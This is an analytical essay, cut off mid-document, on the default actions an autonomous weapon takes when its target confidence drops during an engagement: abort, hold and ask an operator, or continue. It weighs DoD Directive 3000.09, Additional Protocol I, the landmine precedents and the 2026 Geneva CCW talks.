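# What an autonomous weapon should do when it loses confidence during an operation

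## Background: how a weapon comes to doubt, and what it can do next

A loitering munition is a small drone that carries a warhead. It circles over an area until its operator or its software picks a target, and then it dives. Suppose one starts diving at 50 metres a second towards a truck 400 metres away, because its software has matched the truck to an enemy missile launcher with a score of 0.93. Two seconds later the score drops to 0.55, with six seconds left before impact. The munition can continue the dive, pull up and circle again, or turn away for good, depending on a choice someone made before launch.

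Every weapon that selects or tracks targets by itself, whether a drone, an air-defence battery or an armed ground robot, needs a default action, which is what it does without a new order once its confidence falls below a set level. Confidence is the system's own estimate, usually a number from 0 to 1, of how likely a judgement such as "this truck is a launcher" is to be right. Calibration is how well those estimates match the system's actual accuracy. In a well-calibrated system, about nine in ten of the judgements scored at 0.9 are right. The engagement threshold is the lowest confidence at which the system may fire. A confidence collapse is a fall below that threshold during an operation, as has just happened to the munition above if its threshold is 0.8.

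Two errors are then possible. A mistaken engagement is firing on something that is not the intended or a lawful target, as when the truck turns out to be a milk tanker. A missed engagement is failing to fire on a real threat or a valid target, as when the launcher survives and shoots an hour later. Any default that makes one of these rarer tends to make the other more common. The Department of Defense accepts this tradeoff in its standing policy on these weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). The directive asks designers to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, and it adds that this does not mean never engaging.

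### From detection to impact

U.S. joint targeting doctrine (Department of Defense, 2018) divides an attack on a fleeting target into steps that include find, fix, track, target and engage. For a single weapon, a slightly finer division is more useful: detect, track, identify, authorise, fire, guide, strike. This section considers how much of each step someone can still undo.

In detection, a sensor registers something, such as a radar echo or a warm patch on a hillside. A false detection only takes up a little attention. In tracking, software joins successive detections into one moving object with a position, a speed and a heading. The software can swap two objects when they cross, but an operator can drop the track and start again. Identification labels the object as friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown. The label is still only data, but it is harder to retract than it seems, because air-defence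 units share tracks over data links and a wrong label can be on several screens before anyone corrects it.

The next step is authorisation, when a person, or a rule that a person set earlier, permits the shot. In American air defence, the commander responsible for air defence across the whole theatre normally holds this authority and can delegate it as far down as the leader of a single team. A counter-order cancels the authorisation if it arrives in time.

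Nobody can recall a bullet after firing it, but some guided missiles can still be stopped in flight. The U.S. Army field manual *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) describes two orders for stopping fire. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing and, if technically possible, to prevent missiles already in flight from intercepting. Commanders use it mainly to protect friendly and neutral aircraft. "Cease engagement" stops the firing sequence against a target but lets missiles in flight continue, and it is usually used to keep two units from shooting at the same track. Whether a missile in flight must break off therefore depends on why the order was given. The condition "if technically possible" matters because a missile with no command link and no means of destroying itself will fly on whatever the order.

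During guidance the weapon corrects its course, and it has fewer options as it nears the target, until it makes a strike that cannot be undone. With six seconds left, the loitering munition may have the speed and height to climb away. With one second left, it is 50 metres from the truck and can at most disarm its warhead or steer for open ground, if there is any.

### Four sources of doubt

A score of 0.55 does not indicate why it fell. The Department of Defense's definition of "failure" for these weapons groups together malfunctions, software errors, degraded communications, jamming, spoofing (feeding a receiver false signals), decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Sorting these causes by what has become uncertain helps in choosing a default.

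The most familiar doubt is about the target's identity. Smoke may drift across a truck, or a launcher may start to look like a crane as the weapon dives and its viewing angle changes. Another look may well settle the question, which is a reason to wait if the weapon can. But a better camera wouldn't resolve every doubt about identity. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The software may identify each vehicle it finds as a tank with near certainty, but have no way to tell whether that tank belonged to the formation the commander approved.

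A weapon can have a perfect picture of its target but low confidence in its own position. If jamming blocks the satellite signal, the munition has to estimate its position from its own motion sensors, and small errors add up. If the error grows by one metre each second, after five minutes the munition may be 300 metres from where its software places it, possibly outside the area in which its commander allowed it to attack. The same error undermines the obvious remedy of breaking off and heading for a patch of empty ground, because the munition may end up somewhere else.

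When the link to the operator drops, the weapon can no longer ask a question or receive a recall, though its target and navigation may be unchanged. A default of asking a person therefore achieves nothing until the link returns. Armies faced this problem with human crews long before software identified targets. A U.S. air-defence unit that loses voice, data and chat contact with its headquarters switches to what the Army calls autonomous operations and makes its own decisions under the latest published rules. The equivalent for an uncrewed system is lost-link behaviour, which is whatever the system does when contact with its operator fails.

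The health of the sensors and software is the most troublesome of the four. A cracked lens or a corrupted file damages the estimate itself, so the confidence score may drop, or it may stay at 0.93 while the weapon tracks a shadow. Continuing on the last good information requires a way to tell when the information was last good. An abort routine may also fail if it runs on the faulty computer.

A single default for all four sources of doubt, though convenient, would therefore probably be wrong for some of them. The sources can also overlap. Jamming can take away the link and the satellite position together, so a designer who writes four separate defaults still has to specify which one takes priority.

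### Abort, hold and continue

A weapon aborts when it ends the engagement for good, by breaking off, disarming, ditching or self-destructing. It holds when it suspends the engagement but keeps the ability to resume, usually while it queries an operator. It continues when it proceeds on the last good information or the last order. The physical actions involved differ considerably between weapons.

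| | Interceptor battery | Loitering munition | Ground robot with a gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | Cancels the launch, or sends a destruct command to the missile in flight | Leaves the dive, disarms its warhead and ditches on empty ground | Puts the gun on safe and drives back to its starting point |
| Hold | Keeps the missile in its launcher and the radar on the track while the crew queries headquarters | Climbs back to its orbit, keeps its camera on the truck and sends the picture to the operator | Stops where it is, gun loaded but silent, and sends the picture to the operator |
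| Continue | Launches, or lets the missile in flight go on to intercept | Finishes the dive, steering by the last good picture | Keeps firing at the target's last known position |

The Army's term "hold fire" can be misleading here. When applied to a missile in the air, it means an abort in the sense above, because an interceptor cannot stop and wait after launch and can only abort or continue.

Most weapons can hold only for a limited time. The ground robot can sit still for hours if it isn't under fire, but a munition with ten minutes of battery must attack or give up if no answer has come before the battery runs out. Any weapon that holds therefore needs a second default for when its time runs out.

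A weapon in motion has a default behavior even if nobody designed one. If a missile's software froze in flight, the missile would hit whatever lay at the end of its present course, and might well kill someone. A gun at rest doesn't fire without a command, so if its software froze, it would at worst miss an engagement. Doing nothing when in doubt is therefore a cautious choice for the gun but not for the missile.

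### Rules that already allot the doubt

Commanders had to tell people how to handle uncertain targets long before they had to tell machines. They do this mainly through rules of engagement, which are orders stating when and against what a force may fire. The U.S. Army's air-defence rules cover, among other things, the right of self-defence, the criteria for identifying aircraft, and who may authorise a shot.

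Identification can be positive or procedural. Positive identification relies on observing the object itself, by eye, by its electronic emissions, or by IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. Procedural identification relies on whether the aircraft is in the right corridor at the right height, heading and time. The Army normally prefers positive identification, but units generally use a mix of both. A match score like the munition's is an attempt at positive identification by software.

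How sure a crew must be before it fires depends on the weapons control status, an order that an air-defence commander declares for a particular area and time. It has three settings:

- **Weapons hold:** units may fire only in self-defence or on the order of a proper higher authority.
- **Weapons tight:** units may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. The Army calls this the normal status.
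- **Weapons free:** units may fire at any target they have not positively identified as friendly.

Tight requires evidence that a target is hostile before the battery may fire, while free allows it to fire unless there is evidence that the target is friendly. Suppose the system rates an aircraft 0.55 likely to be hostile and 0.10 likely to be friendly, with the rest unclear. Under tight, with a threshold of 0.8 for "hostile", the battery holds fire, which puts people on the ground at risk if the aircraft is a bomber. Under free, the battery may shoot, which puts the people aboard at risk if the aircraft is an airliner with a broken transponder. The evidence is the same in both cases, and the commander decided who would bear the risk by choosing tight or free.

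The effect of a confidence collapse also depends on the setting. A drop from 0.93 to 0.55 removes permission to fire under weapons tight, but changes nothing under weapons free unless the system now positively identifies the target as a friend. Anyone who sets a machine's default action is making this kind of choice, with two complications. First, the rules refer to targets that units have identified as hostile, so somebody has to decide what score counts as an identification. Second, the right of self-defence applies under all three settings, so a battery under attack may fire even at weapons hold. The system must therefore also judge whether the battery is under attack, and it can get that wrong.

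### Degrees of autonomy

The Department of Defense classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is designed to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, though it may track them, time the shot and home in by itself. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

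Real systems are hard to fit into these categories, partly because the category depends on how a force uses the weapon as well as on what the weapon can do. Just Security gives several examples. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and destroys radar emitters and was arguably autonomous under the American definition. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", able to intervene, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still decides whether each one engages or aborts. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a selected target after the data link failed. The operator had picked the target, but the weapon's default was to continue, so classifying a weapon as semi-autonomous does not settle what its default is.

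In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive that contains these definitions, and called for annual reviews afterwards. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) points out that the policy has never had a fixed revision cycle before. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would require methods for intervention or termination and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. Those provisions would let a person stop a weapon, but they would not settle what it does in the six seconds when nobody intervenes.

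### Four views

One view is that the weapon should abort, because losing confidence removes the grounds for allowing the attack. A second is that it should hold fire and ask a person, who may know things the software does not. A third is that it should continue, because a commander has already weighed and approved the attack, and breaking off can itself get people killed. A fourth is that no default suits every mission, so each mission's default should be set by weighing the consequences of a mistaken engagement against those of a missed one.

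People who hold these views disagree about values, above all about whose lives should be put at risk, and at least as much about facts. If a machine's confidence scores are unreliable, a rule that triggers at 0.8 may trigger at the wrong moments or not at all. Asking a person helps only if that person can answer correctly in the seconds available, and the record of air-defence crews who shot down friendly aircraft is directly relevant to whether people can. An enemy may also learn what the weapon does when its confidence falls, and then try to lower it.

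## The case for aborting

Suppose the munition breaks off its dive at 0.55 confidence. If the truck was a launcher, it gets away, but the force can look for it again. If the munition carries on and the truck is a milk tanker, the driver dies, and that can't be undone. The case for aborting starts from this difference. A force with an even chance of finding the launcher on each following day has a seven in eight chance of finding it within three days, although the launcher may fire and kill people in the meantime.

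The view also rests on what the commander approved. The commander ordered an attack only on an enemy launcher, because the evidence, including a score of 0.93, pointed to one. The permission lapses when that evidence is gone, much as police can't use a warrant to search a house if they can no longer tell which house it names.

This reasoning can apply even when the software is sure what it is looking at. Since 2017 a group of government experts has met in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. On the last day of its 2026 session, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair distinguished two kinds of target. One is a specific group that the attack's planners have chosen, such as a particular formation. The other is a class of objects from which the system chooses. If the brigade's drones in the earlier example attacked any tank they could recognise, they would be choosing from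 a class. The chair was explaining a definition, not saying what drones should do, but the distinction helps explain why someone might think the drones no longer have authority to attack.

A legal version of the argument comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, and that this person must first be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. The ICRC concedes that others date the start of an attack differently. If the ICRC is right, a weapon that no longer recognises the scene has probably left the conditions its user assessed, and no person would have judged whether a strike there was lawful.

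### The duty to cancel and the presumption in doubt

The main treaty here is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which adds rules on the conduct of fighting to the Geneva Conventions and binds more than 170 states. Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

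The article gives only limited support for aborting because it allows suspension as well as cancellation. A weapon that can hold complies just as well as one that aborts. The article supports aborting over holding only when the weapon can't hold, like a missile in flight, or has run out of time to do so. Its condition is also hard to meet. A fall in confidence from 0.93 to 0.55 weakens the earlier reason for thinking the truck was a launcher, but it doesn't make it apparent that the truck is civilian.

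The case for aborting therefore depends largely on the Protocol's rules on doubt. Under Article 50(1), an attacker who is in doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) requires an attacker in doubt to presume that houses, schools, places of worship and other objects that normally serve civilian purposes are not being used for military action.

Article 52(3) does not quite fit the truck case, because it addresses doubt about how the enemy is using a known object, and here the doubt is about what the object is. Other rules help to cover this kind of doubt. Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. In the ICRC's reading, whenever there is doubt about an object, the law requires an assessment of whether there are enough indications to justify an attack.

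Neither presumption specifies how much doubt triggers it, and states have tried to keep the threshold high. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that Article 50(1) applies only to "substantial doubt" that remains after a commander has assessed the available information. It added that the presumption does not override the commander's duty to protect the troops. France made a similar declaration about troop safety in 2001. Israel, which is not a party, has taken the position that the presumption about objects applies only when the commander sees a significant chance of error.

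In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The tribunal asked whether a reasonable person with the attacker's information could have believed that the victim was a combatant. That test allows some uncertainty, because a person can reasonably believe something without being sure of it.

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and for decades it denied that the presumptions bound it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The Pentagon's 1992 report to Congress on the Gulf War objected that Article 52(3) shifts the burden of establishing a building's use from the defender, who knows it, to the attacker, who often doesn't. The Department of Defense's 2015 Law of War Manual stated that customary law contains no presumption of civilian status.

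In July 2023 the department reversed that passage. The revised manual says commanders must presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. It bases this presumption on the principle of distinction, the rule that attackers must tell military targets from civilian ones. The change matters for a weapon's default action because an American commander may not attack without information pointing to a military target. But the manual gives no numerical threshold for "indicates", so a lawyer could argue either way about whether a confidence of 0.55 is enough.

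Türkiye, another state outside the Protocol, entered a broader reservation in Geneva. It told the expert group that provisions worded as "must" in the group's text apply to each state only to the extent of that state's existing obligations. It said that accepting the wording did not mean acknowledging the provisions as settled customary law. Türkiye was not speaking about the presumptions in particular, but its statement shows how hard it would be to base a universal abort rule on the Protocol alone.

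### Whether a score of 0.55 is doubt

Legal doubt is a person's uncertainty about whether a target is civilian or military. A match score is software's measure of how well some pixels fit a category, so it can be high when a person would doubt the target's status and low when a person would not.

Imagine two dives in which the score for "launcher" falls to 0.55. In the first, the software divides the remaining 0.45 between a tank transporter and an armoured recovery vehicle, both of which belong to the enemy army. In the second, it assigns nearly all of the 0.45 to "milk tanker". With a threshold of 0.8, both munitions abort, but only the second case raises much doubt about whether the target is civilian. If the first munition continued, it might hit something its commander didn't intend, which would still be a mistaken engagement, but it would probably not kill a civilian. A designer who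 wanted the abort rule to follow the law more closely would use the estimated chance that the object is civilian as well as the score for the intended target.

People can also know things that the software doesn't. A soldier on a ridge may have watched the launcher fire a minute ago and kept it in view ever since. If smoke then covers the munition's camera, the software's confidence score drops sharply, even though the people responsible for the attack are still sure of the target. The ICRC worries more about the opposite case, where the software is confident but people have reason to doubt. It describes a weapon set to attack utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, in an area where fleeing civilians drive trucks of a similar shape. The software might correctly score a truck at 0.97 as the right kind, but serious doubt about who is in it would remain.

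The ICRC concludes that the law's categories do not reduce to a formula, and that judgements about a person's status cannot be turned into numerical values in a target profile. This makes it hard to cite the ICRC in support of an automatic abort at a confidence of 0.8, because if no number can establish that a target is lawful, a number probably cannot establish legal doubt either.

The better argument treats the score as evidence. While an operator is watching, it is one piece of evidence among several, and the operator may have good reason to discount it. After the link drops, it may be the only new evidence the operator's side has, and no person can see it. The law addresses people and not machines, as stated in the Geneva group's draft, so the person who launches the weapon has to decide in advance what it should do if the score falls. Choosing to abort is then a human judgement, made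 before launch, that the person would no longer be willing to attack if the score fell that low.

One objection to this comes from the British declaration of 1998, which limits the duty to cancel to those with the authority and practical possibility to do so. Someone who has fired a weapon with no recall link can't cancel the attack and so, on a narrow reading, has no duty to. Supporters of aborting reply that a person shouldn't be able to escape a duty by choosing a weapon that makes it impossible to perform. They can point to Article 57(2)(a)(ii), which requires all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons and methods. Their reply seems right if a workable abort mechanism exists for the weapon. But it remains an inference, because no article of the Protocol requires a weapon to have an abort mechanism, let alone one that responds to a confidence score.

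The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires systems to complete engagements within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intended. A system that can't do so must terminate the engagement or get further input from an operator before it continues. The directive leaves open whether the system should abort or hold for that input, and it doesn't mention a confidence level.

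### Mines and torpedoes that had to give up

The idea that a weapon should disarm itself once nobody controls it is more than a century old. After the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, drifting mines kept sinking merchant ships in East Asian waters. A conference at The Hague responded in 1907 with Hague Convention VIII, on contact mines at sea, which required three kinds of weapon to become harmless by default. In 1996 states set similar requirements for landmines in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

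| Weapon | What triggers the default | What the treaty requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unanchored contact mine (1907) | The person who laid it loses control of it | It becomes harmless within an hour |
| Anchored contact mine (1907) | It breaks loose from its mooring | It becomes harmless at once |
| Torpedo (1907) | It misses its mark | It becomes harmless |
| Anti-personnel landmine scattered by aircraft or artillery (1996) | Time since it landed | No more than 10% fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than 1 in 1,000 still work as mines after 120 days |
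| Anti-vehicle landmine scattered in the same way (1996) | It no longer serves its military purpose | As far as feasible, it destroys or neutralises itself, with a back-up that deactivates it |

The rule on unanchored mines predates data links, but it is a form of lost-link behaviour because it governs what a weapon does once its operator no longer controls it. The torpedo rule also covers a situation close to the munition's, since a torpedo that has missed its target is still armed and moving and could hit anyone's ship.

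The landmine figures are useful because they allow for the default itself failing. The treaty lets up to 100 of every 1,000 scattered mines survive the first deadline, but at most one may still work after 120 days. If the first mechanism performs as badly as the treaty allows, the back-up has to disable at least 99 of the remaining 100. That back-up is self-deactivation, in which the mine stops working because an essential part, usually a battery, runs down for good. The battery runs down without the mine's electronics having to do anything. The same principle would help a loitering munition whose abort routine runs on a faulty computer. Its designers could build a warhead that stays armed only while it receives a steady signal from a healthy system, so that a computer crash disarms it.

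But none of these triggers requires the weapon to estimate its own uncertainty. The trigger is a snapped cable, the passing of thirty days, or a torpedo running past its target. The precedents therefore support aborting well when the link fails, time runs out or a weapon leaves its permitted area. They support aborting on a low confidence score only by analogy, and the analogy depends on whether the score is as reliable a signal as a snapped cable.

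However, the year after states agreed the landmine figures, many of them adopted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, including self-destructing ones. The states that joined the ban did not think reliable self-destruction was enough to make a mine acceptable. The ICRC cites this history as a reason to prohibit some autonomous weapons outright.

### What the Geneva talks have settled

From 2024 to 2026, the CCW's expert group in Geneva worked on a draft that its chair kept revising. The 18 December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says states should ensure that lethal autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation.

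People who favour aborting can fairly cite this measure as support, but it is loosely worded. It uses "should", and its "and/or" means that a weapon with a remote off switch but no means of destroying itself would comply. A weapon that destroys itself after a day in the air but finishes every dive it starts would also comply. The draft doesn't specify any event that must trigger the mechanism, so readers have to infer a duty to abort on low confidence. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the measure is in the part of the draft that the chair set aside for obligations specific to these weapons, separate from the part on existing law. The measure is therefore poor evidence of what the law already requires.

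The draft still included an ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon when the group met for its final week. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, urged states to keep it. The group adopted its report by consensus three days later, after hard bargaining over the text. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been lost, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. The December wording therefore shows where the talks stood then and can't be relied on as the agreed text.

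The adopted report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that this can include a loose network in which one sensor finds a candidate target, another component validates it and a third attacks it, with roles that change with the circumstances. In a single munition with one camera, it is obvious which component's loss of confidence counts and which component must stop. An abort default for a network, such as forty drones sharing their pictures, would have to specify both.

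In November 2026 the CCW's 128 member states held a review conference, where many of them hoped to begin negotiating a treaty. The convention works by consensus, and Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the move. The conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The monitoring group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. No state will have a new treaty duty on deactivation for some time, whatever the drafters say about it.

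The ICRC said it regretted the outcome. Its own proposal goes further than the December draft. The ICRC wants a treaty to require effective human supervision, timely intervention and deactivation or, where necessary, self-destruction or self-neutralisation, but it does not call for a weapon to abort whenever its confidence drops. It mainly wants to prevent that situation by banning autonomous weapons that target people and confining the rest to places without civilians. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also asks states to limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, because these will still be military when the weapon arrives.

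The ICRC comes closest to an abort rule in its arguments about targeting people. It argues that using a weapon that cannot recognise and spare a surrendering or unconscious soldier may, in some circumstances, break the ban on denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Because a person's status can change within seconds, using a weapon that cannot break off an attack in that time would be very hard to justify.

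### Where the munition comes down

A flying weapon that breaks off an attack still has to come down somewhere. A 15-kilogram munition hitting the ground at 50 metres a second carries about as much energy as a one-tonne car at 22 kilometres an hour, concentrated in a much smaller object, so it can kill someone even with its warhead disarmed. If the disarming fails, it may explode on landing or lie live on the ground, where a child could pick it up. Destroying it in the air avoids leaving a live warhead on the ground but scatters fragments over whatever is below.

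Air-defence missiles are heavier and fly much further. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Polish and NATO leaders said it was probably a Ukrainian interceptor fired to defend against a Russian attack. Software had not aborted the shot, but people living under an aborted shot face the same danger.

The rules on civilian harm cover this danger, or ought to. The ICRC says that a user must count all direct and indirect harm reasonably foreseeable at activation. If a weapon is set to abort by default, an abort is foreseeable. So it seems that whoever launches it must consider where it will come down if it aborts, as well as where it will strike, although the ICRC does not spell this out.

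Supporters of aborting can defend it fairly well for slow munitions. Empty ground is easier to plan for than a target because it doesn't move. Before launch, a person with a map can mark several places to ditch the weapon and reject any route that has none. This works only while the munition can determine its position and has enough height to reach one of those places.

If the warhead can't be disarmed, aborting by default has to mean doing the least harm from that point on, which may not mean turning away. Suppose the weapon is diving at a lone vehicle on an open road with houses on both sides. Swerving could kill more people than hitting the vehicle, even if it turns out to be a milk tanker. The case for aborting has to allow for this, so the designers need to set a point in the dive after which the weapon no longer tries to turn.

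### Lost missions and exposed troops

Aborting also stops attacks on real targets. If the score is well calibrated, aborting 100 dives at 0.55 gives up about 55 hits on real launchers to avoid about 45 strikes on something else, not all of which would have killed civilians. On those numbers, aborting isn't obviously better.

Supporters of aborting reply that the 55 are mostly delays. The force can look for those launchers again, with another munition and a better view, but it can't take back any of the 45. The strength of this argument depends on how often a second chance comes. It will often come with a parked radar or a supply depot. A mobile launcher that fires and drives off within minutes may not offer one, and for a unit with four munitions left, each one used up in an aborted attack is a serious loss. If a weapon breaks off a large share of its attacks, its users will also be tempted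 to lower the threshold or switch the default off, and the default would then protect nobody. A separate problem is that an enemy who learns the default may try to trigger it.

The most serious objection to aborting is that it can endanger friendly troops. For example, a ground robot might be covering a platoon as it pulls back across an open field. If dust blinds the robot's camera, its confidence falls and it puts its gun on safe. The robot's caution then puts the soldiers in greater danger, and they had no say in it. Britain and France wrote their declarations with this sort of conflict in mind, and the rules of self-defence, on which the case for continuing relies, are also relevant.

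Defenders of aborting can answer that an abort stops only one weapon. The platoon still has rifles and a radio, and soldiers who can see the field can still shoot. A commander who plans a withdrawal around a robot that may stop firing should have a backup. This is sound advice, but it may not help a platoon that has no backup available.

This answer fails almost completely for interceptors. A battery that cancels its shot at an incoming missile may have no time for another, and the people the missile kills can't be brought back, just as the tanker driver can't. The case for aborting began from the difference between permanent and repairable errors, but here the errors of wrongly firing and wrongly aborting are both permanent. A supporter of aborting can still argue that a machine should not shoot down an airliner full of passengers on a guess. But for this kind of weapon, the argument has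 to rest on the lapsed permission and the law, because there is little hope of trying again.

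## The case for holding fire and asking a person

An air-defence crew that can't tell whether a track is a missile or an airliner may shoot down an airliner if it fires, or let a missile through if it doesn't. If the crew has thirty seconds to spare, it can ask headquarters whether an airliner is due on that heading. Supporters of holding fire apply the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. They argue that low confidence means the weapon lacks information, so it should get more before doing anything irreversible, and that a person is often the best source.

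A person may know things that no sensor on the weapon could detect. Headquarters may have heard that a relief convoy is using the road, or that another unit has already destroyed the launcher. An air traffic controller may be talking to the pilot whose transponder has failed. A person can also withdraw the order. If the two sides agreed to a ceasefire after the munition took off, the munition shouldn't hit the truck even if the truck is a launcher.

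A good answer from an operator can greatly reduce both missed launchers and strikes on other vehicles. In the earlier example of 100 dives at 0.55, 55 of the trucks are launchers and 45 are something else. Instead of aborting, each munition could climb back to its orbit and send its picture to an operator, who also has reports from other units. If the operator is right nine times in ten, the munitions hit about 50 of the launchers and about 5 of the other vehicles.

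The case for asking depends on the operator having information beyond the munition's own smoky picture. If an operator who is right nine times in ten says "yes", the chance that the truck is a launcher rises from 0.55 to about 0.92. If the operator has only that picture and is right six times in ten, a "yes" raises the chance to about 0.65, still below the 0.8 threshold. Nine in ten is also an assumption, and people answering within seconds may be right much less often.

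Asking a person works best when the doubt is about the target's identity. An operator can sometimes also settle a doubt about position by matching the camera's view to a map. Asking may or may not help when a sensor is damaged. The operator will probably notice a crack across the picture, but may be fooled by a clear picture that faulty software has matched to the wrong place.

Holding also avoids the main objection to aborting, because the munition keeps its camera on the truck and can still attack. It satisfies Article 57 just as well as aborting does.

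### What the Pentagon's clause requires

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive is the closest American policy comes to a rule in favour of holding fire. It requires a weapon that can't complete an engagement within its limits to "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The directive repeats this requirement in the criteria that senior officials apply before a new autonomous weapon enters formal development. It exempts some supervised weapons for local defence from that review, but not from the requirement.

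The original version, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012, was narrower. It applied only when a weapon couldn't finish in the time its commander and operator intended. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted that version, compares the two texts in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). He points out that the limit on geographic area is new, and concludes that the department can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. He also notes that the 2012 text required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons would behave this way, while the 2023 text requires them only to "provide sufficient confidence" of it. Here "confidence" means the department's confidence in the weapon, not a match score.

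A smaller change in wording matters more for a hold. The 2012 text required a weapon to terminate or "seek" operator input, and the 2023 text says "obtain". Scharre's note on the clause doesn't mention this change, which may have been tidying. But a munition that radioed a question, received no answer and resumed its dive would arguably comply with the 2012 version, because it sought input before continuing, but it would not comply with the 2023 version, because it obtained none. The newer text also drops the word "human" before "operator", though its glossary defines an operator as a person, so an answer from another computer would not be enough.

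Neither version mentions a confidence score. The 2023 clause refers to a timeframe, a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". A munition with a confidence score of 0.55 may be inside its area, within its timeframe and able to finish the dive. The clause applies to it only if a minimum score of 0.8 can count as one of those other constraints.

The directive doesn't define the phrase, but it ties the constraints to what commanders and operators intend. A commander who orders an attack "only while the match is 0.8 or better" has stated an intention about how the weapon should operate. When the directive repeats the clause for senior officials, it uses "parameters" instead of "constraints", and a numerical threshold is a parameter in the ordinary sense. But lawyers often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things similar to those already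 listed. That reading might exclude a score, because a score is the software's own estimate, while time and place are facts that someone can check with a watch and a map.

The broader reading seems better, but only if someone has set a minimum confidence score, because otherwise the clause has no such limit to enforce. The directive therefore lets a commander apply the terminate-or-ask rule to a confidence collapse by setting a minimum score, but doesn't require anyone to do so. Some collapses may fall under the rule even without a score. For example, a munition near the edge of its permitted area can't be relied on to finish inside that area if it could be 300 metres from where its software places it.

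The directive also requires the controls to show trained operators clearly what they need to do and what the system will do. When the weapon holds fire to ask a person, this suggests a screen with the picture that scored 0.93 beside the one that scored 0.55, a countdown, and a statement of what the munition will do when the countdown ends. An operator who sees only the word "Confirm?" can't tell whether ignoring it will stop the attack or let it go ahead.

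### The 2026 revisions

The White House memorandum's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September 2026. No revised text appears to be public as of early December, though the department may have issued one without publicising it. The 2023 wording is therefore the latest available guide to what American policy requires when a weapon loses confidence.

The memorandum requires AI systems adopted by national security agencies to be controllable, which it defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct it as needed. A weapon that pauses and reports to an operator fits that definition well. But the memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. Someone drafting the new directive could cite that passage against any default that stops a weapon whenever its link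 fails.

CSIS wants the update to widen the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that assigns targets to many drones at once. If the department agreed and kept the terminate-or-ask clause, the clause would apply to that software too. A single loss of confidence in the software could then hold up a whole group of drones until someone answered.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027, which the committee finished on 10 June 2026, would make asking more practical. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require weapons to allow supervision by human operators, give those operators adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Operators need the monitoring data to give useful answers. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which might eventually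 show how often weapons hold fire and how good operators' answers are. Its fail-safe provision would help less, because a distant operator can't take manual control of a weapon without a communications link.

The bill had not become law by 8 December 2026, when the House Armed Services Committee released its final version. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reports that the House Rules Committee planned to meet on it the next day, while the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a measure to keep the government funded. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (House of Representatives, 2026), as the final text is titled, includes narrower sections on standards for networked autonomous weapons against small drones and on autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels. The June draft does not show whether the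 committee's broader provisions survived, because negotiators can drop provisions when they reconcile the two chambers' bills.

### How long a hold can last

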